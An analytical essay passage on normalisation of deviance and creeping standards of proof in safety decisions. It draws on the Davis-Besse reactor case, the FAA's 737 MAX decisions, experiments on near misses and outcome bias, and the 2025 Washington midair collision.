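There had been signs of a leak since 1998. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building so often that workers had cleaned them 28 times by May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters in the radiation monitors, which usually needed replacing every month, clogged hundreds of times. FirstEnergy made the cleaning part of routine maintenance. NRC inspectors knew about these problems, but the measured leakage was within the legal limit and they expected the company to deal with it. This is the clearest example of normalization in the case, and it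 happened years before anyone proposed a shutdown.

### "Absolute proof"

Federal rules allow the NRC to act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant can operate safely. Yet many of its staff told the Inspector General they were unwilling to act against a company without absolute proof of a violation. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles and required a shutdown within 30 hours of finding any. FirstEnergy's own analysis put the number of leaking nozzles at between one and nine. But nobody had seen a leak, and a proper inspection required shutting the plant down.

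One senior official explained that lawsuits were so burdensome that the NRC tried to prepare for a "guaranteed win". In this case the fear of a lawsuit was unnecessary. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the director that the plant would close voluntarily before 31 December if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough. The director confirmed that the company had offered to close the plant without an order.

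NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied to the Inspector General's five findings on the commissioners' behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. The commissioners unanimously rejected four of the findings and accepted only part of the other.

| Inspector General's finding | Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| A wish to spare FirstEnergy expense largely drove the delay | NRC considers cost only after safety, and the staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe |
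| Staff tried and failed to defend an arbitrary date | NRC had always allowed companies to justify a later date, and FirstEnergy did so |
| NRC appeared to require absolute proof before a shutdown | An order does not need absolute proof, and the staff had focused on reasonable assurance |
| The director drafted an order that he never intended to issue | No senior official remembered him raising doubts, and NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made its case |
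| Staff did not record their reasons or fully understand FirstEnergy's offer | Partly correct, but the misunderstanding did not affect the assessment of risk |

Meserve suggested that the Inspector General had confused two kinds of order. NRC would need to establish a leak before penalizing a plant for leaking, but it could order a shutdown without that proof if safety was in doubt. The distinction is sound, and the draft order relied on it, but it does not explain why so many staff told investigators that they needed proof. Either they had misunderstood their powers, or they were giving a convenient reason for a decision that had become embarrassing. The second explanation is plausible because the interviews took place after the cavity had made headlines.

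The commissioners also objected to judging the staff in hindsight. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize them over corrosion that nobody at NRC had known about. This is fair, especially as an inspection on 31 December would have found the same cavity. However, Meserve also argued that the inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks, which also judges the decision by its result. Critics of NRC did the same. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report on the website of the anti-nuclear group NIRS, claimed that the inspection had vindicated the staff who wanted the order, but those staff had been worried about cracked nozzles and had not predicted the hole in the reactor head either.

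### Steven Long's dissent

Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, was one of the three who voted for the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he told the commissioners that the Inspector General and others had misdescribed his position. He had agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to blow out before 16 February, but he had not agreed with the conclusion Meserve relied on, that there was no significant safety concern.

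Long also recalled that in the first vote the managers opposed the order and the technical reviewers supported it, and that there were more managers in the room. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), another NRC official had already denied that managers had overridden anyone.

Long objected to how NRC had reached the decision, without saying that the decision was wrong. He gave two reasons. The first was that managers had replaced the test in the regulations with a looser one. The regulations require an "extremely low probability" that the vessel and its nozzles will leak or break. The managers had asked instead whether the risk of damage to the reactor's core was acceptable. NRC had never set a limit for that risk, but it tolerated plants where the estimate was well above 1 in 10,000 a year. Long calculated that, because backup systems would usually save the core, two of the 69 reactors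 could have a nozzle blow out every year without pushing the average added risk above 1 in 10,000.

Long's second objection was that the demand for proof was circular. The order was meant to obtain information about the plant, but managers would not issue it without information that only the inspection could supply. He thought that NRC was entitled to rely on judgement in this situation, and that leaks at all six similar reactors were good grounds for that judgement. He found it ironic that managers would not treat those leaks as evidence about Davis-Besse, yet accepted a risk assessment based on laboratory experiments and other plants.

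The assessment covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles because FirstEnergy had argued that the other four could not blow out. Those four included the nozzle with the crack running around it and the two where the head had corroded.

Long's second objection is the stronger one, because it takes much weaker evidence to justify an inspection than a closure. At Davis-Besse, however, inspecting the reactor meant shutting it down, which made the inspection expensive.

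### The disputed estimate

The NRC estimated that Davis-Besse had a 1 in 50 chance per year of losing a nozzle, and that such an accident had a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core. Together these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC put the risk for the seven weeks of extra operation at about 1 in 200,000, although its own figures give closer to 1 in 140,000.

GAO concluded that the added risk was too high, because NRC did not normally approve changes to a plant that raised the risk by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. NRC (2004) replied in a letter that GAO had used an intermediate figure. It said that because the plant would run for only seven weeks, the added risk averaged over the year was about 1 in 200,000, which was within the limit. The two agencies agreed about the danger during those weeks but disagreed about how to compare it with an annual limit.

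Long had already identified a problem with NRC's method, which left out the danger before 1 January. By then, NRC had let the plant run for 150 days since its August letter. On the same figures, those 150 days added a risk of about 1 in 45,000, more than twice the limit. Since the test could not justify letting the plant run until 31 December, it could hardly justify another 47 days.

The financial comparison is more favourable to NRC. GAO reported that replacement power during an ordinary 42-day shutdown cost about $23 million. Even with an estimated 1 in 140,000 chance of core damage, spending that much to avoid the risk would make financial sense only if an accident would cost more than $3 trillion. For a $200 billion accident, the chance would have to be about 16 times the estimate for the shutdown to be worthwhile.

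According to briefing papers quoted by NIRS, staff thought the annual risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700. The top of that range is only about 2.4 times the estimate they used, so the uncertainty they recognized would not have changed the result. Leaving out corrosion was the larger error. GAO's consultants thought NRC should have anticipated it because French reactors had already had the problem. NRC answered that boric acid had left only harmless dry crystals at the six similar plants, and that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the head. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to resolve a federal criminal case over what it had told NRC.

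GAO concluded that NRC's process "lacks credibility", but could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. NRC had no specific guidance for ordering a shutdown and used its rules for licence changes, which set out five safety principles. In September 2001, staff thought Davis-Besse failed four of them. GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer had changed that assessment, and one official called the offer "window dressing". NRC did not explain its decision in writing until December 2002. The records neither supported nor refuted the Inspector General's claim that money had driven the decision.

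GAO sided with the Inspector General on the question of proof and described NRC's position as a "Catch-22". NRC pointed out in reply that it had never given a lack of legal grounds as its reason for dropping the order. It also rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the rest.

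### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to regain control, and decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

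On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Even with the directive in force, it expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years in an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

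The estimate of 15 crashes assumed that Boeing never fixed the fleet. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the relevant risk was that of another crash before then. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, if about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash would be between 2% and 3%. It could be twice that, because the fleet would take years to reach its full size, so the same 15 crashes would come from fewer flights.

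All these figures assume that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. The FAA had reason to doubt this. By December investigators knew of two crews that had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had regained control of the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of a failure among the first two was about 2%. The directive told later crews what to do, which should have improved their odds, but nobody knew by how much. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the chance of another crash before July would be above 20%.

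Boeing had more direct evidence. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. The House committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. A simulator trial with ordinary airline crews would have been a cheap way to check the assumption without grounding the aircraft.

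### Reasons for continued flight, and the grounding

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. He regarded the directive as a temporary measure until the new software was ready. Boeing had told an American pilots' union in November that the software might take about six weeks. The FAA's review of MCAS found no breach of the agency's regulations. In February 2019, FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

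Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. This increased the number of people at risk by more than half. Pausing deliveries would have been less disruptive than grounding the fleet.

The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials knew of the December estimate, and the FAA did not tell it who had known. A review board in Seattle had seen the estimate, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. If the people responsible for the aircraft's safety did not know the figure, this is another example of structural secrecy.

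On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people aboard. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said its review gave no basis for a grounding, and that other countries' regulators had not supplied data to justify one. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

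The regulators had much the same evidence on 11 March but disagreed about what to do without proof. Critics can argue that the FAA placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop flights, though defenders can reply that it waited only three days for evidence that was already on its way, and acted when it came. The FAA's decision to let flights continue during the five months before the second crash is harder to defend.

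### The FAA's defence and the review of its method

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision to keep the MAX flying at a hearing in December 2019. He said the FAA was a "data-driven organization", that no number of accidents was acceptable, and that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. A crash's immediate trigger is not its whole cause, and the full investigation took a year, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other, although the House committee thought they did. But the FAA knew enough to require a new design, so it also knew enough to ask whether the aircraft should fly without it.

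Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's risk method in 2020, as Reuters reported in *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*. The reviewers made 13 recommendations in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). They found that the method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would respond and no guidance on allowing for uncertainty. The FAA had only one recognized expert in the method. The reviewers also thought it critical that the head of the agency and senior staff know about and understand the results when a serious hazard was in question.

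The panel's criticisms closely match the weaknesses of the December estimate, but the panel did not examine it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the estimate with the panel.

### Did the standard of proof creep up?

The two cases differ in what shifted.

| What can shift | Davis-Besse | 737 MAX |
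|---|---|---|
| What counts as normal | Clearing away boric acid became routine maintenance | Little sign of a shift, since nobody regarded a crash as normal |
| How a warning is read | Cracks elsewhere were first grounds for an order, then no immediate danger | FAA officials treated the first crash as a "one-off" that trained pilots could prevent |
| How much proof is required | The Inspector General and GAO say that NRC wanted absolute proof, which the Commission denies | No clear evidence of a rise |
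| Who must supply the proof | FirstEnergy first had to justify waiting, but the final vote was on whether an accident was likely | The FAA relied on pilots without evidence that they could cope, then asked for data before grounding |

The charge that the evidence standard crept upward is stronger against NRC. Its written standard was reasonable assurance, but its staff described a much stricter one in practice, and nobody had announced the difference. The stakes were the same on 16 November, when the director called further operation unacceptable, and on 29 November, when he accepted it. The main change between those dates was FirstEnergy's offer, which cut the extra running time from 89 days to 47. That reduced the risk and was a legitimate reason to reconsider, but the draft order had rejected any operation after 31 December without an inspection.

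It is less clear whether the standard had risen. NRC had issued only one shutdown order in 28 years, so it may always have wanted near certainty before closing a plant. If so, the Inspector General found a long-standing gap between the rule and the practice rather than a rising standard.

In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody, but five years later it kept the MAX flying after 189 deaths. The MAX fleet was much larger, so the FAA may have required stronger evidence because a grounding would have cost more. But the FAA also believed that pilots had a procedure for dealing with MCAS, whereas crews could do nothing comparable about a burning battery. Two decisions are too few to separate these explanations.

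NRC has far more material for such a comparison. Its officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If NRC recorded its reasons for these decisions better than it did at Davis-Besse, researchers could check whether staff asked for stronger evidence of danger when a refusal would have forced a plant to close.

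## Experiments on near misses and shifting standards of proof

Nobody can rerun the night before Challenger's launch with a cheaper delay, or the FAA's decision on the 737 MAX with a smaller fleet. Experimenters can come closer by randomly assigning people to groups that read the same story with one fact changed, so that any difference larger than chance must come from that fact. But the stories are short, and the participants rarely have much to lose.

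### Near misses that pass for successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read either that the mission succeeded, that the flaw destroyed the spacecraft, or that the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and significantly higher in both cases than after the loss. The NASA participants judged the lucky escape as leniently as the students did.

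In further experiments, participants controlled a planetary rover and chose between a safer and a riskier course when its wheels might be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about a near miss chose the riskier course more often. Dillon and Tinsley also offered students payoffs that depended on their decisions, so the choice was not entirely hypothetical.

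Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after a near miss but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This does not fit well with the explanation that people learn from a near miss that the danger is smaller than they thought. In the stopping model, people became more willing to go on while p and the stakes stayed the same, which amounts to an unannounced rise in the stopping threshold. An auditor who checked only an organization's risk estimates would miss such a shift.

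The same researchers found a similar pattern with natural hazards. People who knew about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). Newswise reports that this was true of experts in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public, and that some participants bought no insurance. Participants were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

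Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, with some indirect support from gambling research. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* describes two experiments, with 51 and 104 participants, in which people spun a wheel of fortune. Participants rated themselves luckier when the wheel stopped close to a large penalty without landing on it. Feeling lucky is different from accepting more risk, but could plausibly lead to it.

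### Escape or vulnerability

In a near miss, disaster comes close but does not happen. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested whether people's reactions depend on which of these two facts they notice. Participants with varying expertise made decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

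Participants underestimated the danger and took more risk when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that had not occurred, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. For example, a hurricane that weakens before it reaches a town can lead residents to think the town is safe, while a tree that falls just beside an occupied house is more likely to frighten people.

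The engineers at Morton Thiokol could read a scorched O-ring as a seal that had held or as one that had nearly failed. In the experiments, the researchers wrote one of these readings into the story. An organization chooses its own reading, and if it would lose heavily by stopping, it has a reason to prefer the reassuring one. Reactions also vary outside the laboratory. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of farm safety, cites surveys in which near misses made farmers more cautious and others in which near misses made them less cautious.

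### Judging a decision by its result

The lucky manager's good ratings are an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with 20 undergraduates, who each evaluated 15 medical decisions. The students rated otherwise identical decisions higher when they ended well.

Because twenty people are too few to measure an effect precisely, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the cases with 692 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). A 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Each participant read that either the man or his physician had chosen the operation, and that it had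 either succeeded or failed. They then rated the decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large differences. The figures in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are hard to compare with the new ones because Baron and Hershey's students saw several versions of each story and could remember their earlier answers. Everyone in the new study knew about the 8% risk, so the operation's outcome gave them no information about whether choosing it had been sensible.

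Only 44 participants said that the outcome definitely or probably should not affect the rating, and even they rated successful decisions higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. Most participants thought the outcome should affect the rating. Their outcome bias may be more a principle they would defend than a lapse of attention, which would make it harder for an organization to train away. Participants also assigned the decision maker more responsibility after a success than after a failure. A manager who launches against advice and succeeds can apparently expect both approval and credit.

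Aiyer and colleagues tested only one story and told every group the result, so the ratings cannot show whether success improves people's view of a risky decision or failure worsens it. If only failure changes their view, a safe return would do little to make the next risk look acceptable.

Outcome bias also affects readers of accident reports. Because they know that Challenger exploded, they will probably judge the launch decision more harshly than an identical decision on a day when the joint held. The NRC made a similar complaint about its critics after Davis-Besse.

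### Asking more of unwelcome evidence

The research most closely related to gradually shifting standards of proof is *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez. They let volunteers decide when they had seen enough evidence. In one experiment, which Decision Science News describes, volunteers assessed another student by turning over cards with information about him. They stopped after a few cards if they disliked him, but kept looking for something nice to say if they liked him.

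In another experiment, also described by Decision Science News, volunteers put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group appeared to be healthy and the second appeared to have the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

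The students' behaviour can be defended. Most students have little reason to think they are ill, so the bad result was more surprising as well as less welcome, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people examine arguments more closely when the arguments contradict what they already think. An organization convinced that its system is safe might therefore ask for more proof of danger even if a shutdown cost nothing.

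The defence explains why people check bad news but not why they accept good news so quickly. Missing a real illness is usually worse than repeating a test, so the volunteers with a clean result also had good reason to wait before accepting it. In a follow-up, *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998), Ditto and colleagues varied how likely a medical test was to mislead. Volunteers with an unfavourable diagnosis took this into account, while those with a favourable one largely ignored it. The crew at the Macondo well likewise questioned the alarming pressure reading much more closely than the reassuring one.

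In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. At Macondo, the "bladder effect" served as that justification. This suggests that ambiguous warnings should be easier to dismiss than clear ones, which fits NASA's willingness to halt launches over clear problems such as cracked parts and faulty wiring.

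Ditto and Lopez showed that people demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones, but not that the demand grows as the cost of accepting a conclusion rises. A direct test would have participants run a risky system while the experimenter raised the cost of stopping in steps and kept the possible loss the same. If participants' demand for evidence rose faster than the cost, that would be a creeping evidence standard. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

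### Commitment and gradual change

Someone who has approved a risk may also find it harder to reverse course. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), with 240 business students who allocated research money at a fictional company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups each gave it an average of less than $10 million.

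Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek's *Escalation Bias* (1993) tested the effect on 365 participants, mainly with marketing decisions, and found little sign of it. Sleesman and colleagues' *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), which combined many studies, concluded that personal responsibility does tend to increase commitment to a failing course. Staw's students knew that their choice had turned out badly, whereas NASA's managers mostly saw shuttles return safely. Staw's experiment is more relevant to the evening before Challenger's last flight, when stopping the launch would have called years of approvals into question.

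Vaughan's theory depends on small steps, and Gino and Bazerman tested the effect of such steps in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They were less likely to object when the estimates became inflated gradually than when the inflation was sudden. Their task closely resembles that of reviewers who compare each flight with the last. The finding needs independent confirmation, however, because Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after its investigators found research misconduct in other papers of hers. Gino denies the misconduct.

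In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues found that participants were more likely to commit serious bribery when the opportunity came all at once than when they had to work up to it. Those participants were deciding what to do themselves, whereas Gino and Bazerman's were judging other people. Small steps may therefore make reviewers less likely to notice wrongdoing without making people more willing to commit it.

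### When warnings become rare

People's standards might also become stricter if they judge each case by comparison with recent ones. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

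The pattern held for more serious judgements. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw more neutral faces as threatening. Participants acting as reviewers of research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical ones became rare. By analogy, a factory that has eliminated its worst faults may start to treat trivial ones as warning signs. This is the opposite of normalization, and it could help explain why people who raise alarms in a safe organization sometimes seem to be exaggerating.

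Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse, with 22 students. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants stopped calling some borderline dots blue. One would expect the same shift at NASA, where foam damage appeared on flight after flight. The tendency could make an organization stricter as its warning signs become rarer, or laxer as they become more frequent. The researchers tested the laxer direction only with coloured dots, and judging their colour is very different from deciding whether a spacecraft is safe.

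Among 37 students who did the dot task, a sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one, so people's categories can shift even when the change doesn't come in small, hard-to-notice steps. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Other researchers have reproduced the colour effect, including in two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. They agree less about how general it is. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes findings that suggest it depends on social context. Levari (2022) later argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, that it follows from an older theory that people judge an item by its place in the range of items they have seen and by how often the others occur. If so, it might help to show reviewers an undamaged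 part and the original specification alongside the latest damage, although nobody has shown that this works for safety reviews.

### Tests of remedies

Levari and colleagues warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer, told others not to change their standard, and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Participants' standards still shifted in every group, though less among those who could win the bonus.

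In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Dillon and colleagues examined whether a climate that values safety helps observers notice near misses. According to Design World, recognition improved when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. In three related studies, subtle messages about accountability, the project's significance or avoiding risk led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

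These results are encouraging, but examining a near miss critically is easier than halting a project because of it. A message may also become less effective over time, as BP's call for vigilance at Macondo did within weeks.

A more durable remedy might be to judge decisions before their results are known. Aiyer and colleagues recommend this for scientific journals, which can review a study's design before anyone has collected the data. A space agency could do the same by having independent reviewers grade each launch decision while the spacecraft is still in flight, so that a safe return could not improve the grade.

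### From one session to several years

The experiments show that a lucky result can by itself change how people judge a decision or a danger, which accident inquiries cannot establish. Participants had no launch schedule to meet and no major customer to please, so production pressure does not seem to be necessary for the shift, though it may make it worse. Expertise offers limited protection, since NASA staff and risk specialists showed the same tendencies as students.

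The effect over years is much less certain. Suppose each near miss raises an organization's stopping threshold by 20%. Six near misses would roughly triple the threshold if the increases accumulate, but would leave it about where it began if each increase fades before the next near miss. Results from a single-session experiment are consistent with either outcome.

Organizations also differ from individuals in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. NASA recorded each acceptance of damage as a precedent, which preserved a shift in judgement that one person might have forgotten, and a company that promotes lucky managers puts them in charge of later decisions. But an organization can also write down its limits in advance and give outsiders the power to enforce them. Most of the experiments tested people working alone, without colleagues, rules or records, so they cannot show which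 of these influences is stronger.

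## Studies of many organizations, and decisions to stop

Accident inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, so they miss the organizations that came to accept warning signs without coming to harm, and those that stopped in time. Suppose inquiries found that organizations had drifted into accepting warning signs before nine out of ten disasters. If nine out of ten organizations without a disaster had also drifted, those that drifted would be no more likely to have a disaster than those that didn't. If only one in ten had, organizations that drifted would be about 81 times as likely to have one. An investigator who studied only disasters could not tell which was true.

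Comparing many organizations can help with this problem, as can studying decisions in which people under strong pressure to continue either stopped or openly argued about whether to stop.

### Launches, airlines and a review of 33 papers

Space launches are useful for comparison because a failed launch is hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined the organizations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. They also forgot lessons from success faster than lessons from failure, according to a news release from the University of Colorado Denver (2010). If this is right, an organization with a long run of successes learns little from it and may be losing knowledge.

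However, the statistical method may have produced this result by itself. These studies usually predict each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on artificial records of 1,000 attempts, in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to find. The method still showed significant learning from failure far more often than it should have by chance.

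Grouping the attempts by how many failures came before them shows why. Each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure moves the next attempt into a new group. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of successes is highest. This makes success appear to raise the chance of failure and failure appear to lower it, so the method can produce apparent evidence of complacency even from random numbers.

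The critique did not reanalyse the launch data, and it acknowledged that additional controls can weaken the effect. It proposed a different method, which checks how one outcome affects the next few attempts, and applied it to liver transplants. It found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failed operation made another more likely. Surgeons may not learn in the same way as rocket engineers, but the launch result needs to be repeated with a sounder method before it can count as strong evidence.

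In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same kind of learning in American commercial aviation. Airlines improved their safety procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, as The Daily Universe (2016) reports, but near misses led to changes only when the danger was obvious. Madsen advised airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they happen so often, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016).

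This matches laboratory experiments by two of the same researchers, in which people treated lucky escapes as successes. But the airlines may also have been choosing sensibly which events to act on, since they can't redesign procedures after every minor incident. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether the kinds of near miss that airlines ignored later caused accidents.

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest survey of normalization itself. It covers 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. Production pressure was among the most common themes and appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers. However, most of the 33 papers contained no new data, and many of the others were case studies whose authors had generally chosen cases in which they believed normalization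 had occurred. The review therefore mainly shows what specialists think causes normalization. Sedlar and colleagues described their model as untested and could not recommend a specific remedy.

The review also cites a 2013 study that counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions. The counts fell in the years before each of the two shuttle losses, and the researchers thought this was because people had stopped reporting familiar faults, not because they had fixed them. The study avoids one problem of hindsight because it counts all kinds of anomaly, not just the O-rings and foam that turned out to matter. But successful repairs would also reduce the count. Inspection records could show whether the faults continued after people stopped reporting them.

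### Close approaches near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators studied this case, too, because it ended in disaster. Unusually, though, the evidence doesn't depend on what anyone remembered or chose to report, because radar and other automatic systems had been recording near misses for years.

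Jennifer Homendy (2026), the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the board's figures in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| Source | Period | What it recorded near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
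| The FAA's automated risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar records of two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet |

The automated risk system's total of 15,214 encounters was widely reported, including by FlightGlobal. It is less alarming than it sounds, because two aircraft almost a mile apart may be in no danger. The radar records are more informative, and they show about a twelfth as many encounters within 500 feet as within 1,000 feet. If the number kept falling at that rate with each halving of distance, and aircraft of this size touch when their centres are 50 to 100 feet apart, we would expect between 0.1 and 1.2 collisions over the seven years.

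This estimate is crude and probably too high, because pilots who see another aircraft will try to avoid it. Even a tenth of the lower figure would mean a 1% chance of a collision with an airliner, which would easily justify studying whether to move the route. The FAA had the radar data but did not use them to track close encounters before the accident.

The automated system also produced 874 reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none of the reports as near mid-air collisions. Some control tower staff had identified the site of the later collision as a trouble spot and proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but the FAA's air traffic organization resisted. The FAA's own rules required a yearly review of the routes, but the agency could not produce a record of any. In practice, people who wanted to change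 the routes had to make the case against them, while nobody had to show regularly that the routes were safe.

The NTSB explicitly attributed part of the danger to normalization of deviance. Controllers handled the heavy traffic by letting helicopter crews keep clear of aeroplanes by sight, and a tower manager testified that they would "just make it work". One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes told controllers he could see an aircraft before he had found it. These habits resemble Snook's practical drift more than Vaughan's cycle, because they grew out of daily work without a formal decision to accept them. Alarms had also become routine. A conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and the NTSB cited an estimate that more than 80% of such alerts are a nuisance.

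The inquiry could not show how the airport compared with others that had many close approaches but no collision. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define what counts as a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters, which would make that comparison possible.

### The 2002 stand-down

In June 2002 an inspector found small cracks in a metal liner inside a fuel line of the shuttle Atlantis, and further inspections found cracks in the other shuttles. A loose fragment could have been swept into an engine and destroyed it. NASA stopped launching until October while workers welded and polished the liners, even though it was struggling to meet its deadline for the space station. It kept the shuttles on the ground until engineers could justify flying them, without requiring anyone to prove that a crack would cause an accident.

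Ron Dittemore ran the shuttle programme both that summer and in October, when he declined to class the loss of foam as an anomaly, so a general indifference to safety cannot explain the foam decision. It was obvious how the cracks could lead to the loss of a shuttle, and workers could repair them within months. Foam loss seemed only a nuisance, and NASA still did not know how to prevent it.

The stand-down also made the next one harder. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, delays over the liners and another cracked part left no spare time in the schedule before the station deadline. Responding properly to one warning may therefore make it harder for an organization to respond to another.

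### The 2006 launch over recorded objections

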